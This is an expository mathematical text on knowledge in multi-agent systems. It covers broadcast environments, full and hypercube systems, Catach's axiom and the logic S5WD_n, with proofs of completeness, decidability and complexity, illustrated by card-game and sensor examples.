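Agent i's new private state depends on its old private state, its own internal action, and all agents' public actions. It cannot depend on another agent's private state or internal action, so the model cannot represent a player drawing a card unseen from another player's hand.

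Drawing from a face-down deck is also impossible if the deck is part of p_0, because the player's new hand would depend on p_0. For the same reason, no agent can privately measure anything about its surroundings. If the temperature is part of p_0, the model cannot include a thermometer that only agent 1 can read. Agent 0 could announce the temperature, but then every agent would hear it. The modeller could also treat the reading as an internal action that agent 1 picks at random, but the reading would be unrelated to the actual temperature.

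Lomuscio and colleagues introduce the definition by writing that external actions affect only the state of the environment. Their formal assumption is less restrictive, since τ_i takes the whole of α into account, so external actions can also change private states. This is necessary for the card game, because playing a card is an external action that also removes the card from a private hand.

The last assumption is that the actions available to agent 0 depend only on what it observes. Define O_0 like the other observation functions, so that O_0(s) consists of the latest external actions and p_0. The assumption requires that if O_0(s) = O_0(t), then P_0(s) = P_0(t), which means that agent 0 may do the same things in both states. This rules out a dealer who looks at the players' hands before deciding what to announce. Without the assumption, agent 0 could reveal to everyone a private state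 that a player had never disclosed. A dealer can still announce that the players have run out of cards, as long as p_0 includes a count of the cards they have played.

The valuation V is unrestricted, so atomic propositions can describe any part of the state, including facts that no single agent observes, such as "both players hold card 3".

### One move of the card game

In the simplest model of the card game, agent 0 does nothing and its private state has a single value x. Suppose player 1 holds cards 1 and 3 and player 2 holds cards 2 and 3. The initial state is

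s_0 = ⟨ε, ε, ε; x, {1, 3}, {2, 3}⟩.

Player 1 now plays card 3 while player 2 plays card 2. The joint action is ⟨ε·ε, 3·ε, 2·ε⟩, and it leads to the state

s_1 = ⟨ε, 3, 2; x, {1}, {3}⟩.

The two players observe

O_1(s_1) = ⟨ε, 3, 2; {1}⟩ and O_2(s_1) = ⟨ε, 3, 2; {3}⟩.

The observations include the same cards the players have just played and differ only in the last component. Player 1 knows that player 2 started with card 2, because player 2 has just played it, but does not know whether player 2 still holds card 1 or card 3.

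The transition function τ_i removes the card that player i has played from player i's hand. Transition functions must be defined for every joint action, including impossible ones. If player 1 "played" card 2 from the hand {1, 3}, τ_1 would leave the hand unchanged, but the next state would still contain the action of playing card 2. Each player's protocol prevents this by permitting only cards in the player's current hand, which it can do because the player's local state includes the hand. Player 1's protocol could not exclude the cards that player 2 holds, because player 1 does not see them.

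The preprint has two notation errors. The players' rule appears as τ_0 instead of τ_i, and the definition of homogeneity has P_i, the preprint's symbol for a protocol, instead of S_i, the set of private states.

### What agent 0 stands for

Agent 0 stands for whatever the other agents do not control. Like them, it has external and internal actions, a private state p_0 and a transition function, but the logic has no operator K_0 for its knowledge. If a coin lands in full view, its outcome is part of an external action of agent 0, but if it lands under a cup, the outcome comes from an internal action and becomes part of p_0. Agent 0's protocol depends only on the present state, so the past can affect it only through what is stored in p_0, whereas the other agents' protocols can depend on everything those agents have observed.

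The single value x is enough for questions about what the players know of each other's hands. For questions about the undealt cards, Lomuscio and colleagues use a richer p_0, which lists the cards left in each deck and each player's face-up card. With the hands above, p_0 is ⟨{2}, {1}, ∅, ∅⟩ at the start and ⟨{2}, {1}, {3}, {2}⟩ after the move. The players see the face-up cards because the state also contains the actions of playing them, not because they observe p_0.

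No agent observes p_0, but an agent can still know a fact about it whenever the initial states or later public actions connect that fact with what the agent observes. For example, player 1 holds cards 1 and 3 and knows from the start that card 2 is the one left in the deck, because the first component of p_0 is {2} in every initial state where player 1 has this hand.

The sender and receiver from the earlier sections do not form a broadcast environment, because the channel may or may not deliver the bit and the sender does not find out which happened. If delivery is an internal action of agent 0, it cannot change the receiver's private state, so the receiver gets nothing. If it is an external action, the sender observes it and knows at once whether the bit has arrived. Having the sender transmit the bit directly also removes the uncertainty. Every agent observes the sender's external action,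 so broadcast in this sense is always reliable and everyone knows that it is.

### Private state, observation and local state

An agent's instantaneous private state, present observation and local state can each seem to be "what the agent has". The table gives all three for player 1 after the move, assuming synchronous perfect recall.

| | Player 1 after the move |
|---|---|
| Instantaneous private state | {1} |
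| Present observation | ⟨ε, 3, 2; {1}⟩ |
| Local state under perfect recall | ⟨ε, ε, ε; {1, 3}⟩ ⟨ε, 3, 2; {1}⟩ |

Only the local state determines what player 1 knows. The private state {1} leaves out everything public, so computing knowledge from it would wrongly imply that player 1 does not know which card player 2 has just played, although the card is lying on the table.

After a single move, player 1's current observation is as informative as the full sequence of observations. The player still has card 1 and has just played card 3, so the original hand must have been {1, 3}. The two would differ if the players then played their remaining cards and player 1 observed ⟨ε, 1, 3; ∅⟩. From this observation alone, player 1 could not tell whether player 2's first card was 1 or 2, or even whether player 1's own first card was 2 or 3. With perfect recall, player 1 knows both first cards because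 the local state still contains the observation of the first move.

An agent can therefore have secrets that are not part of its current private state. For example, player 1's original hand is no longer part of the state s_1, but player 1 remembers it and player 2 has never seen it.

Internal actions do not appear in any of the three. An agent does not directly observe even its own internal actions, because O_i returns only the external actions and p_i. The agent can learn of them only through their effect on p_i.

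The simple model can be extended with an internal action "swap", in which a player secretly exchanges the card they keep for the undealt card of their own deck. If player 1 plays card 3 from the hand {1, 3} and swaps at the same time, their new private state is {2} instead of {1}. Player 1 remembers holding cards 1 and 3 and now sees card 2, so they know that the swap took place. Player 2 observes ⟨ε, 3, 2; {3}⟩ whether or not player 1 swaps.

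An internal action that does not affect the hand, such as silently counting to ten, does not affect the next state. As with the switch and its faulty light, player 1 cannot know afterwards whether they counted unless the protocol determines it or the modeller stores the action in p_1.

The swap also causes a problem in the richer model of agent 0. When player 1 exchanges card 1 for card 2, the deck should lose card 2 and gain card 1. But τ_0 does not depend on player 1's internal action, so p_0 cannot reflect the change. The simple model avoids this problem because it leaves out the decks and computes the undealt card from the player's own cards.

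### Other definitions of a broadcast environment

Van der Meyden first defined broadcast environments in 1996, and later papers have adapted the definition. Lomuscio and colleagues describe theirs as a slight simplification that leaves out a component incompatible with homogeneity.

The missing component is probably a common observation of the environment's state. *Theory SPRViewNonDet*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of machine-checked mathematics, reconstructs the 1996 results. It has each agent observe the public actions, its own private state and a function of the environment's state that is the same for all agents. Agents could learn something about the environment from this function before anyone has acted, but homogeneity requires that they initially know nothing about it.

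Van der Meyden and Wilke (2005), in *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, kept the common observation and gave up the division of actions into external and internal parts. Their states have the form (q, p_1, …, p_n), where q is a *shared state* that all the agents' actions can affect. A common observation function O_c determines what everyone sees of it, and agent i observes

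O_i(q, p_1, …, p_n) = (O_c(q), p_i).

If agent i performs action a_i and the joint action is j, the next state is

(τ_0(j)(q), τ_1(a_1)(p_1), …, τ_n(a_n)(p_n)).

The shared state can depend on everyone's actions, including the environment's, but agent i's private state changes only through i's own action. The environment's protocol may depend only on q. The card game fits this form. The shared state contains the face-up cards, O_c returns them, and playing a card moves it from the player's private state to the shared state.

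Van der Meyden and Wilke call their version slightly more general than the original, which required every action with an effect on the shared state to be visible to all agents at once. Their version also allows effects that nobody sees and effects that everyone sees only in part. In a secret ballot, for example, two agents vote yes or no and then learn only the number of yes votes. The shared state contains this number, and O_c returns it.

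No broadcast environment in the sense of Lomuscio and colleagues can represent this ballot. If votes are external actions, everyone sees who voted for what. If they are internal actions, they can affect only the voter's private state, so agent 0 cannot count them.

In exchange, their definition lets private states respond at once to others' public actions. Suppose a new rule makes the player who plays the lower card immediately lose the card still in their hand. With the transition functions of Lomuscio and colleagues, player 2's hand can become empty in the same step, because τ_2 depends on both players' cards. In the version with a shared state, player 2's hand depends only on player 2's own action, so it can't become empty until the next step, when player 2 has seen both cards and has to discard.

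The two definitions also use different kinds of protocols. Van der Meyden and Wilke consider only deterministic protocols, so an agent's initial private state and the common observations so far determine its present private state. The initial private state and the first common observation determine the agent's first action, which determines its next private state. That state and the next common observation determine the next action, and so on.

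Gammie (2011), in *Theory SPRViewDet*, gave a machine-checked proof of the corresponding result for a similar class of environments. If two histories have the same common observations and an agent makes the same initial observation in both, then its private states are also the same throughout. All of an agent's private information therefore comes from the start of the run. Gammie's version lets the environment's protocol depend on the agents' private states, which Lomuscio and colleagues rule out.

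Under a nondeterministic protocol, agents can acquire new secrets during a run. For example, if player 1 may either swap or not, the original hand and the public actions no longer determine which card player 1 keeps. Lomuscio and colleagues allow such protocols, and so does the reconstruction in the Archive of Formal Proofs, where the private part of an agent's action is its next private state.

Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden's *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* gives a more abstract version without actions. It starts from a relation s → s′, which means that s′ can follow s. States again consist of a shared state and private states, and replacing any agent's private state with that agent's private state from any other state must give a state in the set. The main condition concerns two transitions, s → s′ and t → t′. If agent i makes the same observation in s and t, and the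 common observation is the same in s′ and t′, then s can also lead to a copy of s′ in which agent i's private state comes from t′.

Under this condition, an agent's choice of its next private state can depend only on its present observation and the incoming common observation, and it cannot affect the shared state or any other agent's private state. Any system with a single agent can take this form, because broadcasting to that agent reveals nothing to others. The original state becomes the shared state, and a copy of the agent's observation becomes its private state.

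The environments of Lomuscio and colleagues satisfy the condition if their states include every tuple of the required form. The latest external actions together with p_0 serve as the shared state, and the external actions are the common observation. Agent i can then replace its internal action in the first transition with the one from the second, which changes only its new private state.

The table compares the five versions.

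| Version | What all agents observe | What can change agent i's private state | What the environment's choices can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lomuscio and colleagues | Everyone's latest external action | All external actions and agent i's internal action | The latest external actions and p_0 |
| van der Meyden and Wilke | A function of the shared state | Agent i's own action | The shared state |
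| Gammie | A function of the shared state | Agent i's own action | The whole state, including private states |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | The public actions and a function of the environment's state | The private part of agent i's action | The public actions and the environment's state |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | A function of the shared state | Agent i's choice, given its present observation and the next common one | No separate protocol; the transition relation covers it |

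Some later work uses a simpler notion of broadcasting. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, defines it as "fully observable actions", which excludes internal actions. The card game without the swap fits this definition.

In the secret ballot, suppose each agent's private state contains its preference, all four combinations of preferences are possible at first, and both agents vote as they prefer. If exactly one yes vote is announced, only the two combinations in which the agents' preferences differ remain possible. An agent that voted yes now knows that the other prefers no, although the other never revealed its vote. The common observation has made the two private states dependent, though they were independent before the vote.

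The condition of Engelhardt and colleagues allows this ballot. It compares only transitions from states in which an agent makes the same observation, and that observation includes the agent's own preference. Voting does not change the preference, so the agent's private state is the same after both transitions, and exchanging the two resulting private states changes nothing. If agents instead observe every external action in full and each internal action involves only one private state, a public event cannot create this kind of link between private states that were independent at the start.

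## What can be proved when private states are independent

In bridge, a player's hand gives some information about the other hands, because a card in one hand cannot also be in another. When two players draw their hands from separate decks, neither hand gives any information about the other. Lomuscio and colleagues worked out which formulas become valid when agents' states are independent in this way. The resulting logic, S5WD_n, is S5_n plus one more axiom.

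The logic concerns knowledge at a single moment, so a system here is a set of global states (l_e, l_1, …, l_n) without runs. "Valid" means valid under every valuation.

### Full systems and hypercube systems

L_e is the set of environment states and L_i is the set of agent i's local states. A system S is *full* if every combination of the agents' local states occurs in it, that is, if for every (l_1, …, l_n) in L_1 × … × L_n there is an l_e in L_e such that (l_e, l_1, …, l_n) is in S. A *hypercube system* is a complete product L_e × L_1 × … × L_n in which L_e has only one element. Every hypercube system is full, but a full system can have many environment states, and these can depend on the agents' local states in any way.

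In the card game of the previous section, each of two players holds two cards from their own deck of three. Each player has three possible hands, so there are nine combinations. If the environment has only one state, x, these nine combinations are the global states and the system is a hypercube.

Suppose the environment's state instead lists the undealt card of each deck. The environment then also has nine states, so the product has 81 elements. Only nine of these are global states, because the hands determine which cards are left. This system is full but not a hypercube.

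Agents in a full system can know something about the environment. For example, a player who holds cards 1 and 3 knows that card 2 is still in the deck. But no agent can rule out any local state of another agent. The initial states of a homogeneous broadcast environment always form a full system, but those of bridge do not.

### Catach's axiom

With two agents, one formula expresses this independence:

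M_1 K_2 p → K_2 M_1 p.

The formula means that if agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 knows p, then agent 2 knows that agent 1 considers p possible. It is known as Catach's axiom, after Catach's 1988 paper.

The axiom is valid on every full system. If the agents' local states are laid out as a grid, with agent 1's state as the row and agent 2's as the column, each agent knows only its own coordinate. The proof uses four states at the corners of a rectangle in this grid.

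| State | Agent 1's local state | Agent 2's local state | What is true there |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | s | t | M_1 K_2 p, by assumption |
| w′ | s | t′ | K_2 p |
| v | s′ | t | M_1 p, which the proof must show |
| u | s′ | t′ | p |

Suppose M_1 K_2 p is true at w. Then K_2 p is true at some state w′ that agent 1 cannot distinguish from w. Let v be any state that agent 2 cannot distinguish from w. Since the system is full, it has a state u that combines agent 1's local state from v with agent 2's local state from w′.

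Agent 2 cannot distinguish u from w′, and K_2 p is true at w′, so p is true at u. Agent 1 cannot distinguish u from v, so M_1 p is true at v. Since v could be any state that agent 2 considers possible at w, K_2 M_1 p is true at w.

This proof doesn't use the environment's states, so it works for all full systems, not only hypercubes. The order of the agents doesn't matter either, because replacing p with ¬p and taking the contrapositive gives M_2 K_1 p → K_1 M_2 p.

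A similar argument shows that one agent in a full system can know that another knows φ only if φ is true in every state, and hence common knowledge. Suppose agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ, and let v be any state. Because the system is full, some state w combines agent 1's present local state with agent 2's local state in v. Agent 1 cannot rule out w, so agent 2 knows φ at w. Agent 2 cannot distinguish w from v, so φ is true at v.

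This does not hold in other systems. In the earlier example, after an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, but the value of the bit is not common knowledge.

### A counterexample with one deck

Now let two players each draw one card from a single deck of three cards, a, b and c. The system has six global states, because the players cannot hold the same card.

| | Player 2 holds a | Player 2 holds b | Player 2 holds c |
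|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds a** | impossible | (a, b) | (a, c) |
| **Player 1 holds b** | (b, a) | impossible | (b, c) |
| **Player 1 holds c** | (c, a) | (c, b) | impossible |

Suppose player 1 holds b and player 2 holds c, and let p stand for "player 2 holds a". Player 1 considers (b, a) possible. In that state player 2 holds a and knows it, so M_1 K_2 p is true in (b, c).

Player 2, who holds c, considers (a, c) possible. In that state player 1 holds card a and therefore knows that player 2 does not. M_1 p is false in (a, c), so K_2 M_1 p is false in (b, c), and Catach's axiom fails.

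The proof for full systems fails here because the fourth corner of the rectangle is missing. That corner would combine player 1's card in (a, c) with player 2's card in (b, a), but no deal gives card a to both players. Every theorem of S5_n is valid on every system, so the counterexample also shows that Catach's axiom is not a theorem of S5_n.

### The axiom WD for any number of agents

With three or more agents, Catach's axiom can be valid for every pair of agents in a system that is not full. Suppose three agents each hold a private bit and it is common knowledge that the number of 1s is even. The possible states are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Any two agents' bits occur in all four combinations, so the axiom is valid for each pair. The system is not full, because the three agents cannot all hold a 1.

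The general axiom therefore has to combine the states of all n agents at once. Write Sφ for M_1 φ ∨ … ∨ M_n φ, which means that at least one agent considers φ possible. The axiom WD is

(Sφ_1 ∧ … ∧ Sφ_n) → SS(φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_n), where each φ_i is an i-local formula.

Each φ_i describes what agent i knows and does not know. Suppose that, for each i, some agent considers φ_i possible. Then φ_1, …, φ_n are all true together in some state at most two steps away, where each step leads to a state that some agent cannot distinguish from the one before.

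In the three-bit example, let q_i stand for "agent i holds a 1", and let φ_i be K_i q_i. In the state (0, 0, 0), agent 2 considers it possible that agent 1 holds a 1 and knows it, and the same is true for the other two agents' bits. The left side of WD is therefore true. The right side is false because the state (1, 1, 1) does not exist.

Without the restriction to i-local formulas, WD would not be valid even on hypercubes. If φ_1 were p and φ_2 were ¬p, the axiom would require a state where p is both true and false whenever some agent was unsure about p. The double S is also necessary. In the card game, suppose both players hold {1, 2}. Neither player considers it possible that both hold {1, 3}, since each can see their own hand. But player 1 considers it possible that player 2 holds {1, 3} while player 1 holds {1, 2}, and in that state player 2 would consider it possible that player 1 holds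 {1, 3} too.

For two agents, WD is equivalent to Catach's axiom. To derive Catach's axiom from WD, let φ_1 be K_1 ¬p and φ_2 be K_2 p. These formulas cannot be true in the same state, so the right side of WD is false. The left side is therefore false too, so M_2 K_1 ¬p and M_1 K_2 p cannot both be true. If M_1 K_2 p is true, then M_2 K_1 ¬p is false, which means that K_2 M_1 p is true.

To derive WD from Catach's axiom, suppose agent 2 considers φ_1 possible and agent 1 considers φ_2 possible. Since φ_1 is 1-local, it is equivalent to K_1 φ_1. By Catach's axiom, M_2 K_1 φ_1 implies K_1 M_2 φ_1, so agent 1 considers a state possible where M_2 φ_1 and φ_2 are both true. Since φ_2 is 2-local, it is also true in every state agent 2 considers possible from there, including one where φ_1 is true. This gives M_1 M_2(φ_1 ∧ φ_2). The other combinations of agents follow from S5_n alone or by a similar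 argument.

### Directed and weakly directed frames

To show that WD is the only axiom S5_n lacks, Lomuscio and colleagues leave out the local states and consider only which global states each agent can distinguish. A *frame* is a set of worlds with a relation ~_i for each agent i. Every system of global states gives a frame whose worlds are the global states, with w ~_i v if agent i has the same local state in w and v. In the frames considered here, every ~_i is an equivalence relation.

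A frame is *directed* if, for any worlds w_1, …, w_n, there is a world w with w_i ~_i w for every i. The frame of a full system is directed, because the system has a global state that takes agent 1's local state from w_1, agent 2's from w_2, and so on.

Conversely, every directed frame comes from a full system. Let agent i's local state at w be [w]_i, the set of worlds that i cannot distinguish from w, and let the environment's state be w itself. Because the frame is directed, the sets in any combination [w_1]_1, …, [w_n]_n have a world in common, so every combination of local states occurs.

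No formula is valid on exactly the directed frames. The truth of a formula at a world depends only on the worlds reachable from it through the relations ~_i. Two directed frames placed side by side, with no links between them, form a frame that is not directed, but any formula valid on both is also valid on the combined frame.

For example, suppose both card players can see a light that is either red or green. Each player's local state now includes the colour, and no global state combines red for player 1 with green for player 2, so the system is not full. But all combinations of hands occur with each colour, so Catach's axiom remains valid.

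A weaker condition allows for such cases. A frame is *weakly directed* if the world w exists whenever w_1, …, w_n are all one step away from the same world w_0. In the example with the light, no world is one step away from both a red world and a green world, so the condition never requires a world that combines them.

If every two worlds in a weakly directed frame are linked by a path, the frame is directed. The proof starts with any worlds w_1, …, w_n and a world that has paths to all of them. If one of the paths has more than one step, we apply weak directedness to the first worlds on the n paths, arranged in a suitable order. This gives a new starting world from which the long path is one step shorter and the other paths are no longer than before. Repeating this eventually gives a world one step away from all of w_1, …, w_n, and weak directedness then gives the world w that directedness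 requires. The weakly directed frames are therefore exactly the disjoint unions of one or more directed frames.

The axiom WD is valid on exactly the weakly directed frames. If a frame is weakly directed and each i-local formula φ_i is true at some world w_i one step away from w_0, then there is a world w with w_i ~_i w for every i. Each φ_i is also true at w, because φ_i is i-local.

For the converse, take w_1, …, w_n one step away from w_0, and let q_i be true exactly at the worlds that agent i cannot distinguish from w_i. Then K_i q_i is true at w_i, so by WD there is a world w where K_1 q_1, …, K_n q_n are all true. Every q_i is then true at w, so w_i ~_i w for every i.

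### Why full systems and hypercubes validate the same formulas

With at least two agents, a formula is valid on all full systems if and only if it is valid on all hypercubes. Every hypercube is full, so it is enough to show that any formula that fails in some full system also fails in some hypercube.

A coin lies under a cup, and two agents cannot see it. The environment has two states, heads and tails, and each agent has one local state. A hypercube in which each agent holds a private bit can imitate this full system, which is not itself a hypercube. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) stand for heads, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) stand for tails. An agent with either bit considers both heads and tails possible, because the result also depends on the other agent's bit. Replacing the coin with the bits does not change the truth value of any formula built from "the coin shows heads" with ¬, ∧, K_1 and K_2.

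The map from pairs of bits to sides of the coin is an example of a *p-morphism*. In general this is a function f from the worlds of one frame F′ to those of another frame F that satisfies three conditions:

- Every world of F is f(u) for some world u of F′.
- If u ~_i v, then f(u) ~_i f(v).
- If f(u) ~_i v′, then there is a world v with u ~_i v and f(v) = v′.

Suppose φ is false at some world f(u) of F under some valuation. Give each world of F′ the same true atomic propositions as its image under f. By the last two conditions, the images of the worlds agent i considers possible at u are exactly the worlds i considers possible at f(u). Every formula then has the same truth value at u as at f(u), by induction on the length of the formula. So φ is false at u, and any formula valid on F′ is valid on F.

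To apply this to an arbitrary full system, we group its global states into *clusters*. Two states are in the same cluster if every agent has the same local state in both, so they differ only in the environment's state. We want to replace the environment's state with private information, as the bits replaced the coin.

The construction adds a token x_i from some set X to each agent i's local state. A world of the new frame consists of a cluster and n tokens. Agent i cannot distinguish two worlds if it has the same token in both worlds and the same original local state in both clusters. The function f uses the tokens to select a member of the cluster. Whatever value any single agent's token takes, f must still be able to select every member, so that no agent gains knowledge from its own token.

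If the largest cluster has a finite number k of members, the tokens can be the numbers from 0 to k − 1. Their sum modulo k determines which member is selected. In clusters with fewer than k members, the surplus sums all correspond to the same member.

Lomuscio and colleagues also cover infinite clusters by choosing an infinite set X at least as large as every cluster. Since X has as many pairs of elements as elements, the first n − 1 tokens can specify which two elements of X to swap. Applying this swap to the last token gives the result. If the last token is fixed, one can choose a swap that takes it to the desired element. If one of the other tokens is fixed, one can choose the rest of the first n − 1 freely and then find the last token that gives the desired element.

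These results require at least two agents. In a hypercube with one agent, the agent's local state determines the global state, so K_1 φ ↔ φ is valid. The formula is not valid in a full system whose only agent cannot see a coin.

### How distributed knowledge separates the two classes

The two classes no longer validate the same formulas if the language includes D, the operator for distributed knowledge among all n agents. Consider

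φ ↔ Dφ.

The right-to-left direction is valid on every system, because distributed knowledge is always true. The left-to-right direction is also valid in a hypercube, because the environment has only one state. The agents' local states together determine the global state, so the agents could work out every true fact by pooling their information. The left-to-right direction can fail when the coin is under the cup. The coin may show heads without the agents having distributed knowledge of this, since neither has any relevant information to pool.

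The imitation with private bits fails here because the agents could pool their bits and work out whether the pair stands for heads or tails. A p-morphism preserves what each agent considers possible, but not what the agents would consider possible together.

More precisely, φ ↔ Dφ is valid on a frame if and only if no two worlds are indistinguishable to every agent. Some full systems that are not hypercubes satisfy this condition. In the card game where the environment's state includes the undealt cards, the two hands determine those cards, so φ ↔ Dφ is valid. Its frame has the same structure as the frame of the simple version with only x.

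Fagin and colleagues found a similar effect in *What Can Machines Know?*, where they call distributed knowledge "implicit knowledge". They considered systems with perfect recall in which the state of the environment never changes and the agents' initial local states determine it. If the language includes D, adding φ → Dφ to the usual axioms for K_i and D gives a complete logic. Without D, S5_n is already complete, so the same formulas are valid in these systems as in systems in general.

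### Completeness

To show that S5WD_n is complete, Lomuscio and colleagues construct a single *canonical model* in which every non-theorem is false at some world. The worlds are the maximal consistent sets of formulas. No contradiction can be derived from such a set, and for every formula, the set contains either the formula or its negation. Agent i considers w′ possible at w if φ is in w′ whenever K_i φ is in w. By a standard result, a formula is true at a world exactly if it belongs to that world.

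The S5_n axioms ensure that the relations in the canonical model are equivalence relations. It remains to show that the model is weakly directed. Suppose w_1, …, w_n are each one step away from w_0. Let Γ be the set of all formulas φ such that, for some i, K_i φ is in w_i. If Γ is consistent, it extends to a maximal consistent set w. For every i, w contains everything that agent i knows at w_i, so w_i ~_i w, as required.

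Suppose Γ were inconsistent. A derivation of a contradiction uses only finitely many formulas. For each agent i, let α_i be the conjunction of the formulas in the derivation that come from w_i. Then:

1. K_i α_i is in w_i for every i, and ¬(α_1 ∧ … ∧ α_n) is a theorem.
2. Since w_i is one step away from w_0, SK_i α_i is in w_0 for every i.
3. K_i α_i is i-local, so by WD the formula SS(K_1 α_1 ∧ … ∧ K_n α_n) is in w_0.
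4. Agents know only truths, so SS(α_1 ∧ … ∧ α_n) is also in w_0.

But no world can satisfy α_1 ∧ … ∧ α_n, so w_0 would be inconsistent, which is impossible. Γ is therefore consistent and the canonical model is weakly directed.

Every non-theorem of S5WD_n is thus false at some world of a weakly directed frame. Removing the worlds with no path to that world leaves the formula false there, and the remaining worlds form a directed frame. This frame comes from a full system, which is the image of a hypercube under a p-morphism. S5WD_n is therefore sound and complete for full systems and for hypercubes with at least two agents. The proof relies heavily on the relations being equivalence relations, and Lomuscio and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for weaker logics such as S4_n, which lacks negative introspection.

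### Decidability and the size of countermodels

A program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem of S5WD_n, because every non-theorem φ is false in some model with at most 2^|φ| worlds, where |φ| is the length of φ.

*Filtration* produces a model of this size. It starts with a directed model where φ is false at some world and merges all worlds at which the same subformulas of φ are true. A formula of length |φ| has at most |φ| subformulas, so at most 2^|φ| merged worlds remain. In the smaller model, agent i cannot distinguish two merged worlds if the same subformulas of the form K_i α are true at both. Every subformula of φ keeps its truth value, so φ is still false at some world.

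The smaller model is still directed. For any merged worlds [w_1], …, [w_n], the original model has a world w with w_i ~_i w for every i. Agent i has the same knowledge at w as at w_i, so it cannot distinguish [w] from [w_i] in the smaller model. A program can therefore decide whether φ is a theorem by checking whether φ is false in any directed model with up to 2^|φ| worlds.

The small model comes from a full system, not necessarily a hypercube, but its clusters are finite, so one can turn it into a finite hypercube by using numbers as tokens. The small model has at most 2^|φ| clusters and each agent needs at most 2^|φ| tokens, so the hypercube has at most 2^((n+1)|φ|) states.

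Checking every model up to this size is slow, and Lomuscio and colleagues left the exact complexity of S5WD_n open in the preprint. They compared it with two known results about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true at some world of some model. Satisfiability is NP-complete for S5 with one agent and PSPACE-complete for S5_n with several agents. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The complexity of S5WD_n follows from results about a logic that mathematicians had studied for other reasons.

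### Two agents and the product logic S5 × S5

In the *product logic* S5^n, worlds are tuples (x_1, …, x_n), and the i-th operator quantifies over all tuples obtained by changing only x_i. In a hypercube, K_i instead quantifies over all tuples with the same x_i.

With two coordinates the two logics coincide. Changing only x_1 is the same as keeping x_2 fixed, so the first operator of S5 × S5 corresponds to the knowledge of agent 2 and the second to that of agent 1. The axioms confirm this, since Bezhanishvili and Hodkinson's *All normal extensions of S5-squared are finitely axiomatizable* defines S5 × S5 by the S5 axioms for each operator together with K_1 K_2 p ↔ K_2 K_1 p.

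This extra axiom requires that if w ~_1 v and v ~_2 u, there is a world z with w ~_2 z and z ~_1 u. This condition is the rectangle from the proof of Catach's axiom. For two agents it is equivalent to weak directedness, so S5WD_2 and S5 × S5 have the same theorems.

Marx studied the complexity of such products in 1999. Bezhanishvili and Hodkinson note that satisfiability in S5 × S5 is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and is generally believed to be larger, so adding Catach's axiom probably makes two-agent reasoning much harder.

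The same result holds for S5WD_n with any larger number of agents. The upper bound holds because one can guess a directed model with at most exponentially many worlds and check it in exponential time. For the lower bound, the problem for n agents is at least as hard as for two, because a formula that mentions only K_1 and K_2 is satisfiable with n agents exactly when it is satisfiable with two. If the formula is true somewhere in a full system with n agents, one can treat the other agents' local states as part of the environment, which leaves a full system with two agents. Conversely, one can add agents with only one local state each to any two-agent system.

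For two agents, adding any further law makes satisfiability easier again. Bezhanishvili and Hodkinson prove that every stronger logic of the same kind has a finite set of axioms and an NP-complete satisfiability problem. For each of these logics, there is a number n such that at least one agent has fewer than n local states in every connected frame the logic allows.

With three or more agents, S5WD_n is not S5^n. The formula

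K_1 K_2 p → K_3 p

is a theorem of S5WD_3, because in a full system K_1 K_2 p is true only if p is true in every state. It is not a theorem of S5^3. Take all triples of 0s and 1s, and let p be true when the third coordinate is 0. At (0, 0, 0), changing the first two coordinates never makes p false, so K_1 K_2 p is true in the sense of the product logic. Changing the third coordinate does make p false, so K_3 p is false.

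Results about S5^n cannot be assumed to hold for hypercube systems with more than two agents. When n is at least 3, S5^n is undecidable and has no finite set of axioms, whereas S5WD_n is decidable and adds only WD to S5_n.

### The axiom of Fagin, Halpern and Vardi

Another kind of independence leads to a different axiom. In *What Can Machines Know?*, which appeared at a conference in 1986 and in a journal in 1992, Fagin and colleagues consider agents such as sensors or robots that observe nature and then communicate about it. The environment's state is a complete description of nature and does not change. They make three assumptions:

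- Agents have perfect recall.
- For each state of nature, every agent has a set of possible initial local states, and all combinations of these can occur.
- The state of nature has no effect on how the agents' local states change, and hence none on whether messages arrive.

Under these assumptions, agents who pool their information can rule out a state of nature e only if one of them could already rule it out alone:

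D¬e → K_1 ¬e ∨ … ∨ K_n ¬e.

There is also a version without D. Let β be a Boolean combination of formulas that begin with any agent's knowledge operator, so that its truth depends only on what the agents know. The axiom is then

β ∧ K_i(β → ¬e) → K_1 ¬e ∨ … ∨ K_n ¬e.

To see why it is valid, suppose the left side is true but every agent considers e possible. Each agent's local state is then compatible with e, so by the assumptions there is a state where nature is in state e and every agent has its present local state. β is still true in this state, and agent i cannot rule the state out. This contradicts agent i's knowledge that e is false whenever β is true.

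Fagin and colleagues illustrate the axiom with two robots, Alice and Bob, and a fact p that completely describes the relevant part of nature, such as whether it is raining in San Francisco. Alice does not know whether p is true. But she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it is true, and that if p is false, Bob does not know it is false. This state of knowledge is consistent with S5_n, but the axiom rules it out.

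To derive the contradiction, let β be "Bob does not know p". Alice knows that if β is true, then p is false. She also considers it possible that p is false. In that situation β is true, so by the axiom Alice or Bob must know that p is false. Alice does not, since she is in the same local state as before, and by assumption Bob does not either.

All three assumptions are necessary. Fagin and colleagues prove that dropping any one of them allows every state of knowledge consistent with S5_n to occur, so S5_n is complete again. For example, suppose the state of nature affects which messages arrive. Let p stand for "the line from Alice to Bob works", and suppose Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob knows p and Alice does not. If the line were down, Bob would not know that it was down, because Alice might have sent nothing. Alice is therefore in the state of knowledge that the axiom excludes.

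The axiom of Fagin and colleagues does not imply WD, because it requires agents' states to be independent only given the state of nature. Suppose the weather is either rain or sun. Agent 1's sensor sometimes detects sun but never rain, and agent 2's sometimes detects rain but never sun. In each weather, every combination of the readings possible in that weather occurs. But the system is not full, because agent 1's sensor never detects sun at the same time as agent 2's detects rain.

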